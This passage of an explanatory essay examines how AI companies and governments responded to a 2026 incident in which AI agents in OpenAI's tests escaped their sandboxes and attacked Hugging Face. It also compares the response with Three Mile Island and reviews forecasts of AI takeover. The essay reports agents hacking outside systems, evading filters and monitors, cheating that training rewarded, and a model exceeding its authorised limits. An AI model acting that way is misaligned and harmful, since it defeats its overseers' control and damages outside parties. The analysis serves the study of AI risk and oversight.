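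The timeline supports him more on how OpenAI responded than on whether it noticed. OpenAI noticed forbidden internet access in May, scanning in June and a hijacked software store in July, but it failed to see what these events had in common and restarted the test. It also failed to notice the RubyGems attack and the probing of Hugging Face in May, and outsiders had to find the evidence.

None of these delays was fatal, because the agents were not trying to take over and people could still stop them once they understood what was happening. By autumn OpenAI was catching some misconduct early enough to stop a training run. Christiano's doubt could therefore be too pessimistic if the monitors keep working on newer models and the companies report what they find. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Christiano asks the world to judge developers by behaviour that outsiders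 can verify. One such check would be whether a company discloses its incidents before volunteers discover them. OpenAI did so with the email scripts in November, but not with the German wiki or RubyGems.

Faster progress would make the same delay much more dangerous. Christiano thinks that within six months of AI fully taking over AI research, algorithms could improve more than they have in the nearly ten years since the invention of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. If that progress came at an even rate, the 103 days before the public learned of the German wiki would bring as much progress as about five years at the old pace. The ten days it took to connect the July attack to OpenAI would bring about six months' worth.

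## Whether a warning changes what companies and governments do

People learned of the July attack while there was still time to act. OpenAI, the company responsible, called it a warning shot for itself and for the world in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). What followed is therefore a fair test of the old prediction that warnings about AI won't move people to act in time.

### Why a warning might achieve little

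Eliezer Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) begins with a 1960s psychology experiment in which Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill in forms while smoke drifted into the room. Three quarters of the students who sat alone reported the smoke. When three sat together, somebody reported it in only 38% of the groups. If each of the three had been as likely to report it as a student alone, somebody would have done so in 98% of the groups (1 − 0.25^3). The students saw others sitting calmly and stayed put.

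Yudkowsky argues that a fire alarm mainly shows everyone at once that leaving will not look foolish, and he predicted that no event would do this for AI. His essay was about signs that human-level AI is near, but its reasoning also applies to accidents. A company that sees its rivals keep training has a commercial reason to continue, as well as the fear of looking foolish that kept the students in their seats.

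In *The Lemoine Effect*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares add a second mechanism. They name it after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who was ridiculed for claiming that the company's LaMDA chatbot was sentient. They argue that the most easily alarmed person raises each alarm too early, others rightly dismiss it because the technology is still weak, and they keep dismissing it after the technology improves. One example is an AI system from Sakana AI that tried to edit its own code to get more time for a task. They concede that such systems were harmless and may only have been acting out a role, but they complain that people once said they would take exactly these events seriously.

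A writer on an effective altruism forum imagines a much worse event failing to serve as a warning. An AI system that controls intensive-care machines kills several thousand patients because it calculates that this would minimise costs and suffering. The deaths are reported one hospital at a time. One hospital blames a power cut, another blames a faulty update, and a bereaved family suspects murder. By the time investigators find the cause, most people have settled on another explanation or lost interest.

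People may also act on a warning but fix the wrong thing. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that within a week of OpenAI's admission, the chip company Nvidia launched an alliance of more than 40 organisations to share open AI tools for cyber defence. Hugging Face had defended itself with Chinese open models because the US government had made American developers limit what their best models could do in cybersecurity. The alliance concluded that defenders need open models. That is reasonable, but acting on it could also put models like those that attacked Hugging Face into many more hands, and nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

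Rules that cover only cybersecurity would have a similar weakness. Better sandboxes might have stopped the July agents, but they would not have changed the training that rewarded cheating. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three outside investigators, expects AI companies to patch problems without fixing the underlying causes. Models could then learn to fool the people doing the patching.

### The case for preparation

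The forum writer proposes explaining the danger beforehand, so that people recognise an event when it comes. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* describes a case where this worked. Its author had read about AI risk for years without quite believing in it, and had laughed at the idea, from Yudkowsky and Soares's book, that an AI would try to escape during a laboratory test. The attack changed the author's mind, partly because it resembled a story the author already knew. The author is only one person and already worked for an AI safety organisation, but it is hard to see how the same news could have had that effect on someone who had never heard the story.

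When Platformer's columnist posted on Bluesky about the agents, some less prepared readers replied that the attack was a marketing stunt. Others said that software has no intentions, or that the agents were only repeating hacker stories from their training data. The last explanation may well be true, but the columnist points out that it is hardly comforting if stories about rogue AI help to produce it.

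Preparation can also mean having a policy ready. A reader of the forum essay suggested planning for "windows of opportunity", the short periods when officials are unusually willing to listen. A campaigner can draft a bill in advance and wait for one of these periods, whereas persuading the public takes years.

Another reader pointed out that accidents are useful even if they don't persuade politicians. Air-crash investigators study each failure and engineers fix what they find, because everyone already wants safe aircraft. The July attack supports this reply better than it supports any of the others. OpenAI's engineers got a detailed record of how their controls had failed, and they began repairs without waiting for a law.

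Some people doubt that governments need a disaster before they take AI seriously. They point to nuclear weapons, which leaders took seriously before anyone had detonated one, because their own countries' survival was at stake. But those leaders responded by building the bomb as fast as they could. A government that suddenly grasps the power of AI might also race to build it.

### What the companies did

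Some apparent reactions to the July incident began earlier. OpenAI published *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) on 20 July, the day before it admitted responsibility for the attack. By then, it had paused internal access to a model trained for long tasks because the model failed in ways OpenAI's tests had missed, and had already restored limited access. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also required the company to halt development of a model with "critical" hacking ability until suitable safeguards were in place.

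The attack did cause the first stoppage. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company immediately stopped research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. The company soon provided a more restricted way to run code, then reviewed each type of work separately.

By 18 August OpenAI had also imposed a two-week pause on reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold, but Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller-scale training continued. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the hold ended on 28 August, the day Cotra published her post.

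OpenAI gave the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that Astra might reach the critical level as its reasons for slowing down. It stressed that the new measures were not simply a reaction to the attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). That is believable because the old rule might have required some pause for Astra even without the attack, though a company would prefer this account to one in which an accident forced it to act.

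Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) announced that the company had halted outside hacking tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. The July attack led to this indirectly, because Anthropic found its own break-ins only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to search. Anthropic still finished two more models by October.

In late July, employees of AI companies made a more general request in "Pacing the Frontier", a non-binding open letter about slowing automated AI development. The attack probably helped attract signatures, but the drafting may have started before it, because a letter with more than 1,300 signatures is hard to organise in a week.

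On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed only to the first. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match that commitment, and that Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". According to ETV Bharat, Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry as a whole had no need to slow down, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns.

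This exchange is the best evidence against Yudkowsky's prediction. Within two months of the attack, the heads of three rival companies had publicly told one another that wanting to slow down was respectable, which is much of what he thought an alarm would do. But outside evaluators don't slow anyone down by themselves, and in November METR found Anthropic improving its models about twice as fast as before. Making it respectable to slow down was not enough while each company still stood to lose by doing so first.

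OpenAI's second pause was broader. After an agent got past an internet filter on 20 September, the company stopped nearly all work in which its most capable models used tools. It resumed on 1 October (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026), after a pause that The Tribune put at 11 days (*OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*). The new incident was the immediate cause of the pause, although the monitoring that OpenAI had added since July may have helped to catch it.

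During the pause, OpenAI set teams of agents to attack its new defences. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed these flaws and, according to The Tribune, said it had found no remaining route that agents "could trivially exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors". That does not rule out routes that take more effort, and the July agents were willing to make a lot of effort. The Straits Times reports that a pilot review by METR and Redwood Research earlier in the year had found a way for agents to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two organisations it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

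The September pause also counts against the Lemoine effect, at least inside OpenAI. If staff had been getting used to alarms, they would have reacted less strongly over time. In late June they saw agents scanning the research network and let the test continue, but three months later OpenAI stopped most of its advanced work after a single agent consulted a chatbot.

OpenAI then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says that in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within the limits of what people had authorised. Those tests led to the decision, and the events of July were not a direct cause. By November OpenAI was selling GPT-6.2 Astra, so customers waited a few weeks. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that it is the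 company's first public model with a "high" rating for AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up the development of new AI, and that it has a critical rating for hacking. The delay was useful if OpenAI fixed the fault in that time, but outsiders can't easily check whether it did.

### What governments did

On 29 September, President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump issued an executive order with it, but executive orders direct federal agencies, not private companies. The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

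The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when officials met the companies again. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December. They are to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the same date.

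One of the controls is meant to keep models from entering computer systems "in unexpected ways". This closely resembles what happened in July, so the attack, or the incidents that came to light after it, evidently shaped the text. The December milestones also support the worry about wrong remedies, because they deal with monitoring and access, and none of them limits how fast a company may train or sets a point at which it must stop.

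The United States and China agreed in late September to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Before the leaders' November meeting in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would cover methods for testing advanced models and a direct channel for reporting serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Afterwards he said that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the meeting included this. The idea is older than the July attack, since Xi and President Biden had agreed in 2024 that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons. The incident channel is a more plausible response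 to the attack, but nothing published shows that the attack led to it.

Trump has refused to slow AI down. In mid-September he rejected guardrails, and in Shenzhen he opposed "anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, though he admitted the technology had "some bad elements". The attack did not cause or change this policy. Trump had already revoked Biden's executive order on AI safety in January 2025, on his first day back in office.

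Most measures with legal force began before the attack or remain unfinished. New York's RAISE Act, which regulates developers of the most advanced models, takes effect on 1 January 2027 but was final by April 2026, when Mondaq published *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. The Federal Trade Commission was investigating AI companies before OpenAI admitted its role, according to Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026). California's lawsuit results from the conduct of OpenAI's agents, but no court has ruled on it.

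| Response | Binding? | How long it lasted | Part played by the July attack | Position in early December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI stops research runs with risky tools, July | No, its own decision | Varied by type of work | Direct cause | Replaced by tighter controls |
| OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning, announced 18 August | No | Two weeks | One cause, with Astra | Over |
| OpenAI holds its largest run | No | Until 28 August | One cause, with Astra | Over |
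| Anthropic pauses riskier training, announced 31 August | No | Several weeks | Indirect cause | Further models trained since |
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter, July | No | A single request | Probably helped | No federal law to slow AI |
| Amodei's essay, 12 September | No | A standing proposal | One of several incidents before it | Progress at Anthropic still fast |
| OpenAI's second pause, 20 September | No | 11 days | Indirect at most | Over since 1 October |
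| GPT-6.1 Astra shelved, reported 28 September | No | Weeks, until a successor came out | Unclear | GPT-6.2 Astra on sale |
| White House accord, 29 September | No | No end date | Helped to shape it | First deadlines on 31 December |
| US–China dialogue, September | No | No end date | Unclear | Military understanding not in writing |
| Trump's refusal to slow AI | A policy, not a rule | Since 2025 | None | Unchanged |

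The risk is still getting attention. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay warning that humanity could lose control of superintelligence. Representative Yassamin Ansari shared it and called on Congress to pause advanced AI development, adding that this "can't wait until 2027", VOA reports. It is too early to say that the July warning has failed, but after more than four months, almost all the measures taken in response depend on companies choosing to keep them.

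### Three Mile Island

The nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania produced binding and lasting change. On 28 March 1979, a relief valve on one of the plant's two reactors stuck open and cooling water escaped. The operators misread their instruments and thought the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply. About half the core melted. The reactor building contained nearly all the radioactive material, and nobody died.

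An earlier warning came in September 1977, when the same kind of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and operators there also cut back the water. The reactor was unharmed because it was running at low power. An engineer at the manufacturer urged his company to send operators clearer instructions, but the instructions never reached Three Mile Island. OpenAI's staff made a similar mistake in early July 2026, when they repaired their software store and resumed testing without understanding what the agents' message board meant.

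The response to the second accident was very different. Within two weeks, President Carter appointed the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, which reported after seven months. *The Need for Change* (1979) traced the main problems more to people and organisations, including the regulator, than to equipment. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission issued no new operating licences for about 11 months and then required changes to training, control rooms and emergency plans. It kept the plant's undamaged reactor shut until 1985.

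The industry also began to police itself. In December 1979 the power companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends experienced staff from member companies to inspect one another's plants. *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), by Joseph Rees, explains that the companies cooperated because they believed another serious accident at any plant could put them all out of business. Insurers later took the institute's ratings into account, so a bad inspection could cost a company money.

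Most of what made the warning last was in place before the accident. The United States already had a regulator with the power to keep a reactor switched off. The regulator also had a 1975 report, led by Norman Rasmussen, which had found that small leaks and human error contributed a great deal to the risk of a meltdown. After the accident, officials could return to that analysis and withhold a licence. This strongly supports the view that preparation decides what a warning achieves, and it suggests that preparing institutions matters at least as much as preparing public opinion.

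Three Mile Island also shows how easily people overestimate a warning's effect. Reactor orders in the United States had collapsed in the mid-1970s, before the accident, as costs rose and demand for electricity slowed, yet many people blame the accident for the end of reactor building there. Similarly, Astra may account for some of the pauses that people credit to the July attack.

AI differs from nuclear power in ways that mostly make the response harder. Unlike a damaged reactor, AI can move elsewhere and become more capable while a commission investigates. American power companies mostly had local monopolies, so one that shut a plant for repairs did not lose its customers to a rival, as an AI company might. Inspectors could trace the accident to a valve and the operators' training, whereas nobody can yet identify the part of a model that makes it cheat. The accident also threatened people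 who lived near the plant and could name the source of the danger, while the July agents mainly harmed another technology company.

AI companies can respond to a warning faster than the nuclear industry can, because a sandbox can be changed in days while rebuilding a control room takes years. The accord's outside auditors might also become something like the nuclear industry's inspectors if companies start to lose money or customers over bad audits.

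Even a response as successful as the one to Three Mile Island would come too late if Cotra's forecast of six months is right. The commission's report took seven months, the inspection institute nearly nine, and the regulator's detailed requirements more than a year and a half.

### The time gained

The summer pauses did not delay progress relative to Cotra's forecast, because they had ended or were already public when she published it, so she could take them into account. Of the dated stoppages at OpenAI, only the 11 days in September and October fall within her six-month forecast period. That is 6% of the 184 days, at one company. If every leading developer had stopped completely for 11 days and progress had then resumed at its old rate, the capabilities due on 28 February would have arrived on 11 March.

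Monitoring could slow OpenAI more than the pauses. OpenAI estimates that its monitors add roughly 20% to the computing power used by the runs they watch. If it monitored all its work with a fixed stock of chips, monitoring would use a sixth of its computing power. If that slowed all progress by a sixth for the whole six months, OpenAI would lose about a month. This is an upper limit, because the monitors do not cover all of its work and progress depends on more than computing power. A company under pressure could also cut back on monitoring.

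Cotra's forecast assumed that security would stay roughly as it was, so better security could also make it fail. OpenAI has isolated its research systems more strictly, extended its monitoring and started to reward models for stopping when a task is impossible. It is also training them to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents. If those changes work, agents that could have set up a hidden deployment in August may be unable to in February, even if the pauses gained little time. The security changes have had the most public testing, but OpenAI did that testing itself. Better software also does not prevent people from repeating the decisions for which Cris Thomas of the security company Semgrep blamed OpenAI. Thomas noted that people had designed the experiment, lowered the guardrails and kept it running after the first warning signs.

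Of the new government measures, only the accord has deadlines within the six months. If the companies meet them, their boards will finish their first compliance reviews four weeks before the end of February.

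## What probabilities forecasters give

How much the accord's deadlines matter depends on how soon AI could take over, which several forecasters have estimated. Paul Christiano has given the most direct estimates. In November he told Patel that a takeover within a year looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". In the lectures summarised by Christiano and Wiblin, he warned that any such figure is a subjective opinion, because no quantitative model or set of similar past events can supply one.

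The AI Futures Project is a small nonprofit known for *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario starting in April 2025 in which AI companies automate their own research. Its members forecast when AI will reach two milestones. The first is a superhuman AI researcher, a system so good that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up its AI. The second is a top-expert-dominating AI, which is better than the best human experts at virtually everything. After METR's study of Anthropic, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) moved the forecast dates for both much earlier. Their colleague Daniel Kokotajlo, *AI 2027*'s lead author, then discussed the prospects with Ege Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, in the interview *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026).

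Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic CEO warns of AI-driven botnet 'swarm' taking over the entire internet* quotes Dario Amodei's worry that within 6 to 12 months a swarm could take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He put the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars but gave no probability.

Larger groups expect slower progress. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute (2026) asked its panel about artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Superforecasters are people with unusually good records at predicting world events. In July, Metaculus, a public forecasting site, had about 1,900 people forecasting the "first general AI system".

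The table also includes a forecast Cotra published in January on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, and an estimate of extinction risk from Qubit's *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?* (2026).

| Forecaster | Event | Period | Condition | Probability | Stated in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, to Patel | AI takeover | One year | None stated | Nearer 10% than 1% | 16 November |
| Christiano, to Patel | AI takeover | One year | Developers take no precautions that slow them much | Well over 10% | 16 November |
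| Christiano, to Patel | Superintelligence | One year | Development does not slow | About 1 in 3 | 16 November |
| Christiano, in Christiano and Wiblin | AI takeover | None stated | Companies build AI as fast and as easily as they can | About 50% | November |
| Cotra, on Planned Obsolescence | Loss of control that even the US military could not reverse | By the end of 2026 | None stated | 0.5% | January |
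| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | In 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown | "Likely" | 10 November |
| Lifland and colleagues | Top-expert-dominating AI | Before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown | 35–65% | 10 November |
| Kokotajlo, to Patel | Misaligned AI systems in charge | "A couple years" | No substantial slowdown | "Probably" | 27 November |
| Kokotajlo, to Patel | Intelligence explosion driven by software | Three years | None stated | Over 50% | 27 November |
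| Erdil, to Patel | Intelligence explosion driven by software | Three years | None stated | 10–20% | 27 November |
| Mowshowitz | Superhuman AI researcher | In 2027 | None stated | Somewhat under 50% | November |
| Mowshowitz | Point of no return | In 2027 | None stated | "Unlikely", no number | November |
| AI Futures team, in Qubit | Human extinction through misaligned AI | None stated | None stated | 10–30% | By August |
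| Amodei, in Tom's Hardware | Swarm able to take over the internet | 6–12 months | None stated | No number | September |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AGI | By 2050 | AGI arrives before 2100 | 50% | April–May |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AGI | By 2047 | AGI arrives before 2100 | 50% | April–May |
| Metaculus | "First general AI system" | By October 2032 | None stated | 50% | July |

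### Why the figures don't compare

Most of the rows forecast what AI will be able to do, and only a few forecast what will happen to people. A company could own a superhuman AI researcher and still control it. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander thinks there is an even chance that at least ten years will pass between AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI that actually does half of them. But that delay comes from employers and regulators, and an AI swarm that seized computers would not need to wait for them.

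Forecasts that sound alike may concern different events. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project said he was very worried that humanity might no longer be in control of its future within 3 to 12 months. Mowshowitz quotes an OpenAI employee who complained that some people use such phrases as euphemisms for extinction, while others mean a gradual loss of influence.

The conditions differ too. Dividing Christiano's 10% for a takeover by his one in three for superintelligence would seem to give a 30% chance of takeover once superintelligence exists. But the one in three assumes that nobody slows down and the 10% doesn't, so the division means nothing. (A takeover might also come before superintelligence.)

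The no-slowdown condition matters more if a slowdown is likely. Qubit reports that Kokotajlo polled an audience of about 100 people, about 40% of whom worked at leading AI companies. He asked how far ahead a company would be when it fully automated its research, and how much of that lead it would give up for safety. The typical answers were three months and a third of that lead, or one month. A show of hands is weak evidence, but a one-month pause would barely change most of the forecasts in the table.

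The panel's medians look later than Christiano's figures partly because its definition of AGI is demanding and partly because METR's study had not yet come out. The medians assume that AGI arrives before 2100. The panel's median probability of that was 80%, so its overall probability of AGI by 2050 is only about 40% (0.8 × 0.5).

News reports also sometimes change the period a forecast covers. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, put the chance that AI kills everyone at more than 10% "within the next decade", but Tom's Hardware paraphrased this as by the end of the decade. That shortens the period from ten years to about four, which more than doubles the implied risk per year.

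### From a year to six months

Christiano's figure is for a year, while Cotra's forecast was for six months. If the risk is the same in every month, a 10% chance over a year becomes

1 − (1 − 0.10)^(1/2) = 5.1%

over six months. It is slightly more than half of 10% because a takeover in the first half of the year rules out one in the second.

A constant risk is hard to reconcile with Christiano's reasoning that the danger grows as AI improves. If the second half of the year is three times as dangerous as the first, the first half carries a quarter of the accumulated risk, and the probability for that half is 1 − 0.9^(1/4), or 2.6%.

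Christiano's year also started in mid-November, so only 104 days of it fall before 28 February. His forecast therefore implies only about a 3% chance of a takeover by the end of February if the risk is constant, and about 1.5% if it rises as above. The chance of passing the point of no return by then could be higher, since that comes before the takeover.

Erdil's 10–20% over three years is 3–7% a year if spread evenly, while Christiano gives a one in three chance of superintelligence in a single year. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. But he and Kokotajlo agreed that even Erdil's odds are high enough that society needs a plan, which it does not have.

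### A takeover without a warning

None of these forecasters gives a probability that AI will take over without another warning first, although Cotra's doubt is about that possibility. Gao's market gave a probability only for a related event, a warning shot that met one very strict definition.

The missing number, the probability of a takeover without a useful warning, is the chance of a takeover multiplied by the chance that, if one happens, no useful warning came first. Christiano puts the first at about 10% for one year. For the second, there are only illustrative figures, such as those in the earlier waiting-time example. If serious visible incidents come once every four months on average, the chance of a year without one is 5%, and the product is 0.5%. If only failed attempts to take control count as warnings, the chance of a year without one is 74%, and the product is 7.4%.

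The second figure is about 15 times the first, and the only difference is what counts as a warning. Both may be too low, because an AI takeover within a year would mostly happen in futures where progress was very fast or agents hid well, and those futures have the fewest visible incidents. People could also miss or ignore an incident that did occur.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

Cotra first became known as a forecaster for a 2020 report that estimated when companies would have enough computing power to train human-level AI. Its central estimate was in the 2050s, and by 2022 she had moved it to 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* attributes the error mostly to algorithmic progress, the input she had admitted spending the least time on. She assumed that better algorithms would make training about 30% more efficient each year, but the true figure was nearer 200%.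 This and some smaller errors in the same direction led her to expect effective computing power to grow 3.6-fold a year, when it actually grew 10.7-fold. Over five years, those rates compound to 600-fold and 140,000-fold.

Her later forecasts have been both too high and too low. In December 2024 she predicted the scores AI would reach on several benchmarks by the end of 2025, and nearly all her predictions were too high. She underestimated the leading companies' annual revenue, predicting about $17 billion when the actual figure was $30.5 billion, though the starting figure she was given may have been too low.

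For the end of 2026 she predicted a 24-hour time horizon and an ECI of 169. By March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, she had raised her time-horizon forecast to more than 100 hours. The ECI record passed 169 in November, although Epoch had changed its method by then. She was also fairly confident that AI would not write a publishable paper for a top mathematics journal from scratch this year. If the hundreds of results OpenAI claimed in October hold up, she was probably wrong about that too.

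So she doesn't consistently exaggerate. But her record also shows how much one badly chosen input can distort a careful forecast, and current estimates depend on inputs that are no better known.

Most other forecasters did worse. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared predictions with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Most people on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected an 80% time horizon of three hours by the end of 2026, and models reached it in April. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open mathematics problem was about 2054. An AI system appears to have solved one in September 2026, though nobody has formally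 validated the proof.

The leaders of AI companies were the main group that was too optimistic, and only slightly. Todd suggests that what they expected in six months usually took six to 18 months. Applying that rule to Amodei's forecast of a swarm would give a date between early 2027 and well into 2029. That range is too wide to be very useful, and the rule is based on predictions about products and benchmarks rather than botnets.

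These records are a good reason to move the panel's dates earlier, but a weaker reason to raise anyone's estimated probability of a takeover, because no forecaster has a record on that. Todd notes that the people who expected AI to have little effect on employment and economic output by now were right. Forecasters can therefore underestimate how quickly AI's capabilities will improve and still be roughly right about its effects on the world.

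The AI Futures Project has moved its forecast dates later and then earlier. Its December 2025 model put the arrival of an automated programmer in May 2031 and of superintelligence in July 2034, about four years later than its older model had (一色, 2026, *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*). In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported slightly earlier dates in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Three months later, all three expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had assigned less than a 4% chance to the speed-up they now infer from METR's study.

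Their methods also still give different dates. One version of the model, adjusted to fit METR's estimate, gives a median of February 2027 for the superhuman researcher, the last of Cotra's six months. An extrapolation from employees' reports of their own productivity gives mid-2028.

Events have mostly lagged behind *AI 2027*, by its authors' own grading. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put the pace at roughly 65% of the scenario's, and by October Todd was citing 70–90%. A critic quoted on Second Thoughts objected that the 65% came mainly from benchmark scores and data-centre construction, and that AI had raised researchers' productivity by only 17% of the predicted amount. One of the scenario's authors replied that company revenue had since moved ahead of the scenario.

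In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI's contribution to the pace of progress was five months ahead of the scenario. If both assessments are right, the scenario's weakest prediction became one of its strongest within a few months. The jump could be real, since productivity gains can compound, or one of the two measurements could be poor. The later one relies on a single company's redacted data.

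Mowshowitz, in *AI #194*, thinks that many people overreacted to METR's study, partly to make up for not having reacted earlier. He also expects critics to declare the alarmed forecasters discredited if 2027 passes quietly, but argues that these forecasters should lose only a little credibility. A simple calculation supports this. Suppose a reader thinks the true risk of a takeover that year is equally likely to be 10% or 1%. The chance of a year without a takeover is 90% in the first case and 99% in the second, so after such a year the reader should still give the higher figure a 48% chance of being right, down from 50%. Careful forecasters therefore shouldn't be blamed for a quiet year, but experience will also hardly ever correct a bad estimate of this kind.

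### A small circle

Mother Jones points out that the people who raise these alarms belong to a small network of nonprofits concerned mainly with existential risk. The most obvious example is Cotra and Christiano, who are married. METR, whose evidence several of them cite, has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. One co-author of the Anthropic study was offered a job by Anthropic during the project and turned it down. METR would now require someone in that position to step aside.

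Those ties could bias the forecasters in either direction, since having friends at an AI company might make METR's staff gentler or more alarmed. A more serious problem is that many of the forecasts draw on the same evidence. The AI Futures Project names METR's study as the biggest reason for its new dates. Christiano told Patel that the study had changed his view more than anything else in the days before the interview. Three alarmed forecasts in November are therefore much weaker evidence than three that reached the same view from separate data, and if METR is wrong about Anthropic, all three will be wrong.

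Some critics suspect that the autumn's burst of publicity was coordinated, and Jordan Schneider asked whether it had been on ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*. The writer Jasmine Sun described a community whose members had argued over whether to talk to figures such as Bernie Sanders and Tucker Carlson at all, and she called the resulting alliance surprising.

The best reply to the charge of cliquishness is that outsiders can test the arguments without trusting the people who make them. Toby Ord did so when he used the public data to challenge METR's estimate. Erdil can criticise the circle's reasoning about computing power without sharing its assumptions, and he still arrives at 10–20%. Financial interest also doesn't explain Kokotajlo's views well, since he was willing to lose about $2 million in shares when he left OpenAI rather than give up the right to criticise it. This is evidence that he is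 sincere, though he could still be wrong.

In November OpenAI published data about its own research that were richer than what Anthropic had allowed METR to release, and less alarming. On a measure similar to METR's main one, Mother Jones reports, OpenAI found only a small increase in the rate at which its models improve. OpenAI has its own reasons to appear under control, and Anthropic may have sped up more. But forecasters who changed their forecast a lot because of Anthropic's figures should reverse part of that change. The AI Futures Project and Christiano gave their numbers before OpenAI's data came out.
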